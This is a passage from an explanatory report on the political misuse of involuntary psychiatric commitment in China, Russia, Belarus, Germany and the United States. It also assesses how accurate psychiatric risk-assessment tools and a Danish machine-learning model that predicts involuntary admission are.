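A finding of no mental illness did not always prevent commitment. Lv Qianrong, an activist from Anhui, said doctors told him in 2018 that their tests had found no mental illness but they had to admit him because the police had ordered it. In January 2019, a doctor in Chongqing asked the activist Zhang Jilin for his views on patriotism and democracy, then told him he had no mental illness. Police returned Zhang to a detention centre for 37 days and then took him to a different hospital, which kept him for another 28 days. He got out by promising in writing never to discuss politics in public.

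Mou and Gardner suggest that police sometimes prefer commitment to other kinds of detention because it can last for years without evidence or a trial. Administrative detention requires little evidence but ends after 15 days at most. A criminal case can lead to a long sentence, but police have to gather evidence and get through a trial. Xing Shiku, a petitioner in Heilongjiang province, was committed in 2007 and was still in the hospital in 2022. But 49 of the commitments lasted a month or less, and some of these were probably meant to keep people quiet during a political meeting or an anniversary.

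Psychiatric hospitals also took people whom detention centres had turned away. Zeng Jiping, a retired soldier in his seventies, had petitioned for more than 20 years over an attack on him and his wife. In 2017 a detention centre refused him because he was too old and had been there too often, so police took him to a psychiatric hospital. Another former soldier, Deng Fuquan, said his hospital resisted releasing him even after the police agreed to it, because it earned more by keeping him.

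### Evidence from inside the hospitals

In its 2025 investigation *I had anti-government views so they treated me for schizophrenia*, the BBC confirmed 59 cases of hospitals admitting people on mental health grounds after they had protested or challenged the authorities. Reporters spoke to the people or their relatives, or read court documents. Some people, such as the labour protester Jie Lijian, appear in both this investigation and Safeguard Defenders', so the counts of 59 and 99 cannot simply be added.

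One of the 59, Zhang Junjie, held up a blank sheet of paper at his university in 2022 to protest against censorship and China's Covid lockdowns. On his eighteenth birthday two men drove him to what they said was a Covid test centre. It was a hospital, where staff tied him to a bed and told him that his opinions about the Party and the government meant he must be mentally ill. He stayed 12 days. A few weeks later police linked him to a video of illegal fireworks, and he was hospitalised again for more than two months.

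Testimony like Zhang's comes from people with a grievance, so it is worth looking for other evidence. BBC reporters booked phone consultations with five doctors at four hospitals and made up a story about a relative who had posted anti-government comments. Four of the five doctors confirmed that police brought in such patients. One said the psychiatric department had a type of admission called "troublemakers". A doctor at the hospital that had held Zhang said police visited former patients at home to make sure they took their medicine.

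The BBC also obtained the medical records of Song Zaimin, a democracy activist admitted to hospital for the fifth time on 31 May 2024. In its notes, the hospital described him as "talking a lot, speaking incoherently, and criticising the Communist Party", and wrote that police, doctors and his residents' committee had "therefore" sent him for involuntary treatment. It also mentioned false statements online, slogans and illegal meetings. The date may be significant because Chinese police often round up activists around the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which was four days later. Thomas Schulze, president-elect of the World Psychiatric Association, read the notes for the BBC and said that nobody should be committed for what they described. The record is unusually strong evidence because the hospital wrote it for its own use and gave criticism of the Party as a reason for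 admission.

Mr Li, whose real name the BBC withheld, protested against his local police in 2023. Hospital doctors told him that he was not ill. The police then chose an outside psychiatrist to give a second opinion, which is normally a safeguard for the patient. The psychiatrist diagnosed bipolar disorder, and the hospital held Mr Li for 45 days.

Mr Li sued because he feared that police could use the diagnosis, which hospitals can share with them, to lock him up again at any time, but he lost. On the official website of Chinese court decisions, the BBC found 112 people who had sued police, local governments or hospitals over involuntary hospitalization between 2013 and 2024. Only two won. About 40% of the 112 had been in dispute with the authorities, so most of these lawsuits may have had nothing to do with politics. The website also seems incomplete, as five other cases the BBC had investigated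 were missing. Some of the claims may have been weak, but the courts offer people in Mr Li's position very little protection.

Huang Xuetao, a lawyer who helped draft the Mental Health Law, told the BBC that the number of people held against their will had recently surged, which Huang blames on a lack of checks and a weaker civil society. This is an informed impression, and most of the people best placed to test it have had to stop monitoring such cases. A group of citizen journalists collected more than 200 reports of wrongful hospitalization by the authorities between 2013 and 2017, when police arrested its founder. The Chinese embassy in London told the BBC that the law explicitly prohibits unlawful detention and that the Party had reaffirmed the need to improve the mechanisms around it.

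### The Russian criminal route

Russia relies mainly on its criminal courts to commit dissidents. The rules are in the Criminal Code of 1996, which Laskowska (2026) surveys in *Compulsory Medical Measures in the Criminal Code of the Russian Federation*. The steps are much the same as in Soviet times. An investigator, for instance in a case over "fakes" about the army, sends the defendant for a psychiatric evaluation. A judge who finds the defendant mentally incompetent can then order "compulsory medical measures" with no end date. The patient leaves when a medical commission decides the patient has improved.

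The evaluation itself can also serve as a threat. A defendant named Suvorova told Meduza, in *‘Compulsory medical measures’ How punitive psychiatry returned to Russia in wartime* (2024), that the main aim was to put her in a mental hospital so that she would become "more compliant". She said investigators had told her several times beforehand that everything would be over if she pleaded guilty.

Alexander Gabyshev, a shaman from Yakutia in Siberia, is the best-known patient. Police arrested him in 2019 while he was on his way to "exorcise" President Vladimir Putin from the Kremlin. By October 2024 he had spent three years and eight months in compulsory treatment, one of the longest periods on record for a current political case, according to The Moscow Times' *49 Russians Targeted in Soviet-Style Punitive Psychiatry* (2024). Others have received psychiatric treatment on top of a prison term,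 including Maria Ponomarenko, a Siberian journalist who was already serving six years for supposedly defaming the armed forces.

Russian psychiatrists do not always do what the police seem to want. Index on Censorship describes the arrest of Alexey Sokirko, who was wearing a T-shirt that read "I'm against Putin". He asked the officers whether "I'm against Stalin" would be allowed, and they called a psychiatric team. The doctors concluded that he did not need to be in hospital.

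### How many Russians?

Several organisations count Russian cases, and their figures appear to conflict because each includes different things. OVD-Info is a Russian legal aid group. Memorial is a human rights organisation that Russia has banned, but its political prisoners project still keeps lists. Agentstvo and 7x7 are independent news outlets. The UN Special Rapporteur on human rights in Russia is the Bulgarian expert Mariana Katzarova.

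| Who counted | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OVD-Info | At least 84 | Defendants in political cases whom courts have ordered into treatment since 2022 |
| OVD-Info | 63 | People with political convictions who were in treatment in mid-2026 |
| Memorial | 48 in 2025, 57 in mid-2026 | People in treatment at the time in politically motivated cases |
| Agentstvo | Fivefold rise | Court orders in 2023 compared with the yearly average for 2021 and 2022 |
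| 7x7 | At least 53 | Activists and opposition supporters sent for treatment from 2022 to 2024 |
| UN Special Rapporteur | About 23 a year since 2022, about five a year before | Uses of forced psychiatry against critics, including opponents of the war |

OVD-Info's two figures differ because 84 is a running total, while 63 excludes anyone whose treatment has ended. The Standard's *In Russia dozens of dissenters are held as psychiatric patients* specifies that Memorial's 48 consisted of 46 hospital inpatients and two prisoners receiving outpatient treatment. When these counts agree, it is partly because they share cases. Agentstvo worked from data that OVD-Info, Memorial and another rights group, First Department, had already compiled, and it had found only 36 cases between the start of the war and the summer of 2024 (Russian Life, 2025).

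Eighty-four orders in roughly four and a half years is about 19 a year, not far from the Special Rapporteur's figure of 23 a year, reported in Slovo pro Slovo's *Russia revives Soviet methods of suppressing dissent, says UN expert*. She had also documented 51 individual cases by September 2025.

These numbers are small compared with political imprisonment as a whole. At the end of 2025, 4,843 people were in custody in cases with clear signs of political motivation and unlawfulness, according to Political Prisoners Memorial's *Political Repression and Political Prisoners in Russia in 2025* (2026). OVD-Info's 63 patients are equal to about 1.3% of that total. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different organisations about half a year apart, and the larger one includes 714 Ukrainian soldiers. Still, an estimated quarter to a third of political prisoners in the Soviet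 period were held in psychiatric hospitals, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

Counting committed dissidents may soon become harder. On 4 June 2026 Russian officials put OVD-Info on their list of "extremists", and anyone who now works for it risks a long prison sentence, as Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) warns.

### The APUS report

The most detailed recent study of these cases is *You're Not Getting Out of Here* (2026), by the Russian human rights project APUS. APUS spent two years interviewing prisoners on psychiatric wards, their lawyers, psychiatrists and former prison service staff, but its researchers could not enter the wards or see sealed medical files.

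APUS found that civil activism is often a reason for ordering a psychiatric examination. One human rights advocate told the researchers that medical reports in political cases cite a "thirst for justice", an "active life position" or "harsh criticism of state authorities" as evidence of illness, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increasingly Uses Forced Psychiatric Treatment to Silence Political Dissent*. Soviet psychiatrists had listed "struggle for the truth" as a symptom of sluggish schizophrenia. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian outlet and not neutral about Russia, but it got these details from The Moscow Times.

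When prisoners appeal or dispute an expert's opinion of their sanity, officials may treat this as further proof of illness. They may respond the same way when relatives ask for a second opinion. Patients can therefore end up confirming the diagnosis whether they accept or contest it.

Former patients described staff strapping them to beds and giving them strong drugs such as haloperidol, an antipsychotic. A lawyer said many people spend their first week on a ward for violent patients, whether or not they have been aggressive, simply as a display of power. In some institutions, inmates work as orderlies and beat patients. Investigators, rather than doctors, sometimes decide how harsh the treatment will be. One of the researchers said an investigator "comes in and explains how he'd like the person held".

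### Has the Soviet system returned?

Despite these findings, two of the APUS report's authors, using the pseudonyms Olga and Arina, said in Meduza's *Has Russian punitive psychiatry returned?* that Soviet psychiatry is not back. Olga thinks punitive psychiatry as a system ended with the Soviet Union and that today's cases are less coordinated. Doctors now tend to work from a defendant's existing medical history, whereas Soviet doctors could diagnose sluggish schizophrenia in someone with no history at all. The state also has easier ways to silence people, including prison, fines and the label "foreign agent". A prosecutor asked for the well-known activist Oleg Orlov to be sent for treatment, but he was not sent.

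Arina said that Russia showed none of the markers she would expect to see: invented diagnoses, forced hospitalization and the deliberate targeting of prominent critics. She and Olga blame much of the cruelty on bad institutional habits that affect all psychiatric prisoners.

Others disagree. Katzarova told reporters in Geneva that punitive psychiatry "has returned as a tool against anti-war voices". Dainius Puras, a Lithuanian psychiatrist and former UN Special Rapporteur on the right to health, also says Russia is again using compulsory treatment for political purposes, and points to courts' reliance on state-appointed psychiatrists. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Expands Use of Soviet-Style Punitive Psychiatry Across Russia* predicts the practice will keep growing unless foreign criticism increases, though it concedes that psychiatric confinement costs more than other kinds of intimidation.

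Part of this disagreement is about words. Katzarova and Olga both say that the state uses psychiatry against critics. Olga calls compulsory treatment one of the state's instruments against dissent and says that the rights workers she knows now see a steady pattern. But she denies that a central system processes dissidents in bulk. Only about one political prisoner in eighty is in psychiatric treatment, which supports her on that point.

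Arina's markers are less convincing as a test of political misuse because they describe Soviet methods, not why the authorities committed the person. Suppose a man with a long psychiatric history writes online that Russia should leave Ukraine. His diagnosis may be sound, but without the laws against criticising the war there would be no criminal case or court order, and he would still be at home. That commitment is political even though nobody invented an illness. It would not be political if he had set fire to an inhabited building while psychotic, because most countries would send him to a secure hospital for that, whatever he thought of the war. The totals do not show how many cases are of each kind.

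Punitive psychiatry in Russia now mostly affects little-known people in the provinces, according to CNE News' *Russia uses punitive psychiatry just as in the Soviet time*, and most Soviet victims were probably little known too. The lack of famous patients is therefore weak evidence that the practice has ended. One of the people Political Prisoners Memorial recognised in *From forced psychiatric treatment to long prison terms* (2026) had been sent to a psychiatric hospital over the words "death to the fascist occupiers".

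Arina also suspects that commitments have risen simply because political prosecutions have. That can explain only part of the jump in 2023. Memorial knows of 1,227 new defendants in political cases in 2022 and 1,442 in 2023, an 18% increase, while Agentstvo found a fivefold rise in orders for treatment. But courts often rule about a year after the charge, and the totals were so small that a few dozen cases could change the ratio, so the figures do not prove that officials adopted a new policy.

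### Belarus

Belarus, Russia's closest ally, appears to use compulsory treatment in a similar way. RFE/RL's *Belarus Holding At Least 22 Political Prisoners In Psychiatric Hospitals*, published on 1 November 2026, takes its figure from rights groups' latest count. In April 2025, UN experts said in *Belarus*, a statement from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), that trials ending in transfers to mental hospitals were allegedly held behind closed doors, and that they doubted the reasons were medical. Patients are reportedly cut off from the outside world and under the unrestricted power of the head physician.

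Belarusian political prisoners in ordinary prisons may be released early, but those in psychiatric hospitals are not eligible for parole, amnesty or pardon, according to *Forced psychiatric treatment* by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Their detention also has no fixed end. A diplomatic deal that frees prisoners through pardons could therefore exclude those in hospital.

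## Can it happen where courts are independent?

Courts in the Soviet Union, China, Russia and Belarus have rarely stopped officials who wanted a critic committed. People who alleged wrongdoing have also been taken to psychiatric wards in democracies with independent courts. In Germany, a man spent more than seven years in psychiatric hospitals after judges treated his accusations about a bank as part of a delusion. In New York, police officers took a colleague to a psychiatric ward weeks after he reported manipulated crime figures.

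### Gustl Mollath

Gustl Mollath ran a car-tuning and tyre business in Nuremberg, and his wife advised wealthy clients at HypoVereinsbank, a large German bank. They separated in 2002. He accused her and her colleagues of secretly moving customers' money to Switzerland, and she reported him for assault. In *Der Fall “Mollath” und die Folgen*, the legal scholar Kaspar (2014) finds it plausible either that an embittered man became deluded and dangerous or that his ex-wife used false charges to silence him.

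The bank investigated his claims. Its auditors concluded in March 2003 that all the claims they could check were true, and it dismissed several employees, but it kept the audit to itself. That September, Mollath gave a local court a 106-page folder that included a letter from the bank mentioning the investigation. In December he filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors thought his claims were too vague to pursue and never asked the bank what it had found.

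The tax office also dropped the matter. In February 2004, Otto Brixner, a judge in Nuremberg, told the office by phone that Mollath was about to have a psychiatric assessment. According to the report of a Bavarian parliamentary inquiry, the Bayerischer Landtag's *Schlussbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses zur Untersuchung eines möglichen Fehlverhaltens bayerischer Justiz- und Finanzbehörden* (2013), the call confirmed the tax investigator's view of Mollath as a crank and habitual complainer. The inquiry's majority thought the investigator would have closed the file anyway. In a dissenting report, *Minderheitenbericht Untersuchungsausschuss Fall Mollath* (2013), opposition members blamed the call for the closure. Either way, doubts about Mollath's sanity had begun to count against his accusations before any psychiatrist had examined him in hospital.

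Brixner presided over Mollath's trial in August 2006. The court found that Mollath had beaten his wife and choked her unconscious in 2001, held her in their flat for about ninety minutes in 2002, and later damaged the cars of people connected with her or with the legal proceedings. It acquitted him because he might not have been responsible for his actions, then committed him as a danger to the public. The psychiatrist who assessed him had relied on files and five weeks of observation, without a thorough interview.

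The judges said it did not matter whether the money transfers had really happened. They considered it delusional that Mollath linked almost everyone he dealt with to the scandal. In their written judgment, they gave only one example, a psychiatrist who had withdrawn from the case because he considered himself biased.

German law gave Mollath an appeal and yearly reviews, but for years neither helped him. The Federal Court of Justice rejected his appeal in February 2007 without hearing new evidence. After that, a court in Bayreuth repeatedly sided with the psychiatrists who thought he was ill. One psychiatrist had questioned the diagnosis in 2007, and another, commissioned by Mollath's side, rejected it in 2011.

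The 2011 review went wrong in how it handled a prediction of further offences. The court's outside expert wrote in February that he could not reliably quantify the risk. In May he told the court that his wording had perhaps been a little too soft and that the probability was "very high". The judges adopted the May estimate without explaining why they preferred it, and an appeal court upheld their decision.

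Germany's constitutional court ruled in *BVerfG 2 BvR 371/12* (2013) that both decisions had violated Mollath's right to liberty. It held that judges must make the forecast themselves and that the mere possibility of further offences cannot justify continued detention. The lower courts had ignored facts in his favour from the expert's own report: he had become calmer, expressed no wish for revenge and caused no trouble on leave from the ward. They had also failed to discuss how his divorce, years earlier, affected the risk of another assault.

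Mollath had little chance of improving his forecast through treatment, and an innocent, healthy man might well have refused it as he did. The hospital complained that he would not work through his offences in therapy, but he denied having committed them. He also refused medication because he considered himself healthy.

Publicity finally helped. In late 2011 a newspaper and a television programme reported on the bank's investigation, and prosecutors obtained the audit about two weeks after asking for it. By then it was too late to prosecute any offences by the bank's employees. A year later Bavaria's justice minister told prosecutors to seek a retrial. The regional court in Regensburg rejected both their application and one from the defence, as Kow (2013) reported in *Wahrheit und Wahn*.

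On 6 August 2013 a higher court ordered the retrial after all, and the hospital released Mollath. The court ordered it because the named doctor's son, not the doctor herself, had signed the certificate describing his wife's injuries. That reason was unrelated to his diagnosis or the bank. Mollath had been in custody for seven years and five months, and the constitutional court ruled twenty days after his release.

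The new trial ended in August 2014 with an acquittal and an award of compensation (DW, *Mollath acquitted*, 2014), but the court upheld part of the original accusations (Kaspar). Mollath then appealed against his own acquittal and lost. *Revision nach Freispruch* (Safferling, 2016) examines this unusual appeal.

This is a doubtful example of political misuse. The inquiry's majority, which came from Bavaria's governing parties, found no conspiracy. It also disputed the audit's most quoted sentence, and the auditor conceded that the sentence was probably wrong because some of Mollath's checkable claims had turned out to be false. A man facing the same assault charge and diagnosis might have been committed even if he had never mentioned the bank. Still, Mollath's accusations became central evidence of his illness, and for eight years no public authority obtained the document that could have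 shown how much of what he said was true.

### Adrian Schoolcraft

Adrian Schoolcraft was a police officer in Brooklyn who secretly recorded his supervisors. In October 2009 he told the department's internal investigators that his precinct was downgrading serious crimes and discouraging victims from reporting them. On 31 October he went home early, saying he felt ill.

That evening a deputy chief, Michael Marino, led a group of officers into Schoolcraft's flat. When Schoolcraft would not go with them, Marino classed him as an "emotionally disturbed person", which allowed officers to take him to hospital by force. They handcuffed him and brought him to Jamaica Hospital in Queens, where he spent six days. They had found and taken one of his recorders, but a second kept running.

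The police had some reason to think he was under strain, because a department psychologist had taken away his gun that spring. But nobody said he had attacked anyone.

The hospital's independent judgement was the check that failed. New York's emergency procedure lets a hospital hold someone for up to 15 days without a judge's prior approval if a doctor finds a mental illness likely to cause serious harm and a psychiatrist confirms it within 48 hours. Doctors can hardly make that judgement well if they depend on the police for an account of what happened, and in this case Schoolcraft had accused the police.

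He was released through an ordinary discharge. The department's investigators largely confirmed his complaints about crime figures in an internal report in 2010, but the public did not see it until The Village Voice, a New York newspaper, published it in 2012.

Schoolcraft also sued the city, the officers, the hospital and two of its doctors. In 2015 the hospital, Jamaica Hospital Medical Center, asked for judgment in its favour without a trial and gave its account of events from 31 October onward in its statement of facts in *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al*. In a separate brief in the same case, lawyers for one of the doctors, Lilian Aldana-Bernier, argued that no evidence supported Schoolcraft's claim that she had intentionally caused him emotional distress. The city settled for $600,000 in September 2015, nearly six years after the commitment. The hospital settled later, and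 no jury ever decided why the officers had acted as they did.

Even so, the evidence of political misuse is stronger here than in Mollath's case. A deputy chief does not normally go to an officer's home because the officer left work early, and there was no violent offence that could have led to commitment anyway. The doctors may have been sincere, and if they were, a handful of officers could use commitment against a critic without a corrupt psychiatrist's help.

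### Schizophrenia in 1960s Michigan

Diagnosis can also become politically slanted without anyone planning it. In *The Protest Psychosis* (2010), the psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl examined decades of records from Ionia State Hospital, a Michigan institution for patients the courts considered criminally insane. Before the 1960s, doctors there had diagnosed schizophrenia largely in white patients, including women they described as failing in their household duties. During the 1960s and 1970s, they increasingly diagnosed it in Black men from Detroit, and their notes focused more on hostility and aggression.

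The official definition of schizophrenia was changing too. In 1968 the American Psychiatric Association's new diagnostic manual described patients with paranoid schizophrenia as frequently hostile and aggressive. The same year, two psychiatrists published an article connecting what they called "protest psychosis" with Black Power and other protest movements. A doctor who had absorbed these ideas could find symptoms of schizophrenia in a Black man's anger at the police.

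Metzl blames changing language and racial attitudes more than deliberate persecution. His records come from a single hospital and cannot prove what individual doctors intended. Because the hospital's patients arrived through the criminal justice system, changes in whom Detroit's police arrested could have altered the mix of patients even if psychiatrists had kept the same standards. The case notes and the manual also changed, so arrests are unlikely to explain the whole shift, but nobody can exactly separate the effects of policing and diagnosis.

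This matters for the definition of political misuse used here because purpose is hard to see in any one patient's file. Each Ionia diagnosis might have looked reasonable to the doctor who signed it. The bias shows only when someone compares many patients over many years. Sincere Soviet doctors who diagnosed sluggish schizophrenia were in a similar position.

### Wider commitment in the United States

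American governments are now trying to commit more people, mainly for reasons unrelated to dissent. In a July 2025 executive order on homelessness, President Donald Trump told the attorney general to seek the reversal of court rulings that impede commitment. He also told federal agencies to give priority for certain grants to states and cities that ban street camping and public drug use.

States under governors of both parties have widened their legal tests for commitment. In 2023, California, under the Democrat Gavin Newsom, extended its definition of "gravely disabled" to include people with severe addiction who cannot keep themselves safe, and gave counties until January 2026 to apply it. In 2025, New York, under the Democrat Kathy Hochul, passed a law covering people whose illness leaves them unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. Texas, under the Republican Greg Abbott,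 widened its grounds for emergency detention the same year.

States have also expanded court-ordered treatment outside hospitals. New York introduced it in 1999 with Kendra's Law, named after Kendra Webdale, whom a man with schizophrenia had pushed to her death in the subway. A critical article by Harris (2026), *Forced Psychiatric Care Can Feel Like a “Forever Sentence,” Victims Say*, reports that 48 states and the District of Columbia now have such laws.

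Supporters argue that people with severe psychosis often do not realise they are ill, so they may refuse voluntary help until they freeze on the street or hurt someone. Supporters regard leaving a person in that condition as neglect, and they cite killings like Webdale's as evidence of the danger to the public. The executive order cited a record 274,224 people living on the streets on a single night.

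Critics reply that many people who need treatment cannot get it even when they ask, and that court orders are a poor substitute for the missing services. Harris notes that Webdale's killer had repeatedly sought care and been turned away. Harris also writes that an independent evaluation of Kendra's Law, released in July 2026, supported earlier findings that the orders themselves add no benefit. If so, the benefit comes from the services, and supporters need another justification for the coercion.

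Another worry is that judges may not examine the cases closely. New Yorkers had filed more than 36,000 petitions under Kendra's Law by February 2025, and courts denied 4.4% of them, or roughly 1,600. Judges may defer to doctors, or officials may rarely file weak petitions, but the denial rate alone doesn't show which.

People have also challenged police discretion in court. In November 2022 New York City told police officers they could take someone to hospital if mental illness seemed to prevent that person from meeting basic needs, even if the person had not been violent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Baerga v. City of New York* describes a lawsuit against this and other policies, whose plaintiffs include people who say police detained or hospitalised them against their will. A judge dismissed part of the case in March 2024.

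None of these laws mentions political opinions, and a test based on food and shelter would be hard to use against a campaigner with a job and a home. Criteria that count a person's failure to recognise their illness towards commitment are easier to misuse, because a healthy person will also deny being ill.

One American proposal would have made a political attitude a symptom of mental illness. In March 2025 five Republican state senators in Minnesota introduced a bill to add "Trump derangement syndrome" to the state's definition of mental illness. They described it as sudden paranoia in otherwise normal people in reaction to Trump's policies and presidencies, and listed verbal hostility towards him among its signs. Democrats controlled the chamber, and the bill never became law. It is better evidence of how some politicians talk about their opponents than of a workable plan to commit them.

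### Single cases and organised systems

Nobody has found anything like the Soviet network of security officials, forensic psychiatrists and special hospitals behind Mollath's or Schoolcraft's commitment. Both men also had help from institutions that a dictatorship would have controlled or shut down. Newspapers published their evidence, lawyers sued, and opposition politicians in Bavaria forced officials to answer questions in public. Officials who try to silence a critic in a country with independent courts and newspapers risk exposure, and they cannot count on the next judge or doctor to cooperate.

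But the process inside the hospital and the courtroom was partly the same. Officials passed on their view of the person along with the facts. Later experts and judges gave weight to earlier opinions, and Mollath's denials counted as a lack of insight, as they might have in Moscow. Independent courts did not prevent this, because judges can be free from government pressure and still defer to an expert.

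Both men also had unusually strong evidence. Schoolcraft had a second recorder, and the bank's auditors had already checked many of Mollath's claims. A critic without such evidence might look like any other patient in the files, so the few known cases cannot show how often this happens in democracies.

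## How do psychiatric risk tools work, and how accurate are they?

The judges who kept Gustl Mollath in hospital in 2011 relied on an expert's impression of how likely he was to reoffend. Developers of risk assessment tools want to replace such impressions with measured frequencies, and they have partly succeeded. The established tools rank people by risk better than chance, and some machine-learned models do better still. But often, for most of the people a tool flags, the predicted event never happens.

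### Static-99R and detention after prison

About twenty American states can detain people convicted of sexual offences after their prison sentences end. The US Supreme Court approved this in Kansas v. Hendricks (1997). Leroy Hendricks had a long record of sexually abusing children and had testified that he could not control the urge when under stress. Kansas law allowed the civil commitment of anyone whose "mental abnormality" or personality disorder made them likely to commit predatory sexual violence. Five of the nine justices held that this commitment was not punishment, so the constitutional bans on punishing someone twice or retroactively did not apply.

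The law therefore required a forecast as well as a disorder. Researchers published the Static-99 two years after the ruling, and evaluators in these cases now commonly use a revised version, the Static-99R. The Static-99R is an actuarial tool with ten items, listed in *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*. Age at release scores from −3 points (60 or older) to 1 point (under 35), and earlier sexual offences score from 0 to 3. The other eight items, such as a victim who was a stranger or an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence, add at most one point each. Evaluators can score all ten items from records, without an interview, and different evaluators usually reach similar totals.

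Suppose a man of 30 scores 4 points, one of them for his age. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* gives the official risk levels, in which a score of 4 is "above average". If he is still detained at 60, his score will have fallen to 0, or "below average", whether or not he has cooperated with treatment. Apart from growing older, he can do almost nothing to lower it. None of the tool's ten items concerns mental disorder, so a clinician has to establish that part of the legal test separately.

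In studies covering more than 15,000 people, the average AUROC was 0.66 to 0.68, meaning that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about two times in three. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* found a higher AUROC of 0.79 over five years, but in only 100 people. With a threshold of 6 points, where the tool's highest risk level begins, sensitivity was 73% and specificity 74%. The published percentages correspond to 31 flagged people, 8 of whom committed another sexual offence, which is a positive predictive value of 26%. These figures probably overstate the tool's accuracy, because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing who had reoffended.

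The base rate can be much lower than in that sample. In *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen* (2020), Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues followed 858 people released from Norwegian prisons after sexual offences. Within about six years, 29 of them (3.4%) were recorded as committing another. If the tool had the same sensitivity and specificity there, it would flag about 21 of the 29 and 214 of the other 829, so only 9% of its flags would be right. Official records miss unreported offences, so the true percentages are higher by an unknown amount. Sandbukt and colleagues recommend the tool as a first screen to decide who needs a fuller assessment. Being right about 9% of the people it flags is much easier to defend for that purpose than for detention.

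### Tools in forensic hospitals

Forensic hospitals treat patients who arrive through the criminal courts, and their staff use risk tools to help plan discharge and supervision. More than 400 tools exist for predicting violence and offending. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools. The studies followed 10,460 patients after discharge in twelve high-income countries. Four of the tools had enough independent tests to pool the results for violent reoffending.

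| Tool | Type | Independent tests | Pooled AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10 | The ten history items of the HCR-20 | 3 | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) |
| HCR-20, version 2 | Structured professional judgement | 9 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Actuarial | 4 | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |
| Static-99 | Actuarial | 4 | 0.64 (0.53–0.73) |

The HCR-20's other ten items cover the patient's present condition and future plans, and clinicians spend much of their effort on them. These figures provide no evidence that the extra items improve the ranking. The items may still help clinicians plan treatment, which a count of past convictions cannot do. The newer HCR-20 version 3 had too few suitable studies to be included.

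Some older results look better. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, a 2022 meta-analysis, lists an American study of 939 psychiatric patients in which three statistical models reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.82 for violence in the twenty weeks after discharge. But according to the meta-analysis, the researchers checked the models by resampling the patients they had used to build them. This is an easier test than predicting violence in new patients.

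Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because researchers had not checked calibration. A tool is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 people it gives a 20% risk go on to offend. Judges and clinicians need to know how well a tool is calibrated to interpret the percentage in a report, but only one of the 50 studies reported this. Nine gave sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. Among those predicting violence, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who went on to be violent, ranged from 30% to 74%.

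The outcome label also has a weakness, because researchers in 47 of the studies measured reoffending from official records, mostly new convictions or charges. A patient who hit a relative counted as non-violent if nobody called the police, and a patient whom the police watched closely had more chances to be counted as violent. Ogonah and colleagues advise hospitals not to use these tools to decide how long to keep someone unless independent tests have shown high sensitivity.

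One of the authors, Seena Fazel, also works on a family of simpler tools from Oxford. FoVOx uses 12 items in a free online form to estimate the chance of a violent conviction after discharge from forensic care. Its developers built it from Swedish national records and reported an AUROC of 0.77. In May 2026, *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* tested it on 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023 and reported lower AUROCs of 0.69 at one year and 0.71 at two.

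The estimated percentages were mostly well calibrated, but FoVOx rarely put anyone's one-year risk above 20%. At that threshold, it flagged only 2% of the patients who were convicted of violence within the year. Lowering the threshold to 5% raised sensitivity to 70%, but it also flagged 43% of those who were not convicted. Most violence came from patients the tool had reasonably rated as fairly low risk, because that group was so large. A well-calibrated tool can therefore still fail to identify the patients who will be violent.

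The same researchers then updated the tool to FoVOx2, which adds items such as treatment with clozapine, an antipsychotic associated with a much lower risk of violence in their data. Its AUROC is 0.77, but they measured this on the 906 patients they used to develop it. The original tool also started at 0.77, so the new version will probably score somewhat lower when someone tests it elsewhere.

Another Oxford tool, OxRec, predicts violent reoffending after prison. It uses 14 routinely collected facts and takes less than ten minutes, according to *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, which tested the tool in Tajikistan. The facts include immigrant status, income and neighbourhood deprivation, so two people with identical criminal and medical histories can receive different scores because one is poorer. Anyone can use the calculator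 online, and there is a Russian translation.

### A Danish model that predicts commitment

All these tools predict offending. *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning* (Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts commitment, which also depends on what doctors and officials decide. The model used electronic health records from the Central Denmark Region, where about 1.3 million people live. Each time an adult left a psychiatric ward after a voluntary stay, it estimated whether that person would be admitted involuntarily within 180 days.

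The researchers first turned each patient's records into 1,828 numerical predictors. Of these, 694 described characteristics such as age, diagnoses, medication, blood tests and earlier coercion. Another 750 measured how prominent certain words and two-word phrases were in clinical notes from the previous 180 days. The last 384 came from a language model that converts the general meaning of a text into numbers.

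Perfalk and colleagues trained the model on 85% of the data and tested it on patients outside that data. The best version used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Their supplement lists the settings as 210 trees, each at most two questions deep. The model could combine many weak clues about a patient across these trees, though each tree provided little information by itself.

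The abstract gives 50,634 discharges, while the results section gives 50,364. The second number equals the sum of the training and test sets, so the abstract probably has two digits swapped.

In the test, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.79 in earlier checks within the training data. Perfalk and colleagues acknowledge that this gap makes the exact figure uncertain. The test data included only 136 separate involuntary admissions, though some followed more than one discharge. The results below are for a threshold set to flag 5% of discharges.

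| | Involuntary admission within 180 days | No involuntary admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 109 | 192 | 301 |
| Not flagged | 168 | 5,541 | 5,709 |
| Total | 277 | 5,733 | 6,010 |

Sensitivity was 39%, specificity 97% and positive predictive value 36%, so nearly two in three flags were wrong. This is still a good result for a rare event, since only 4.6% of discharges in the test led to an involuntary admission. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of discharges was right about half the time but missed 88% of the involuntary admissions. A looser one that flagged 20% found 73% of them, but five in six of its flags were false.

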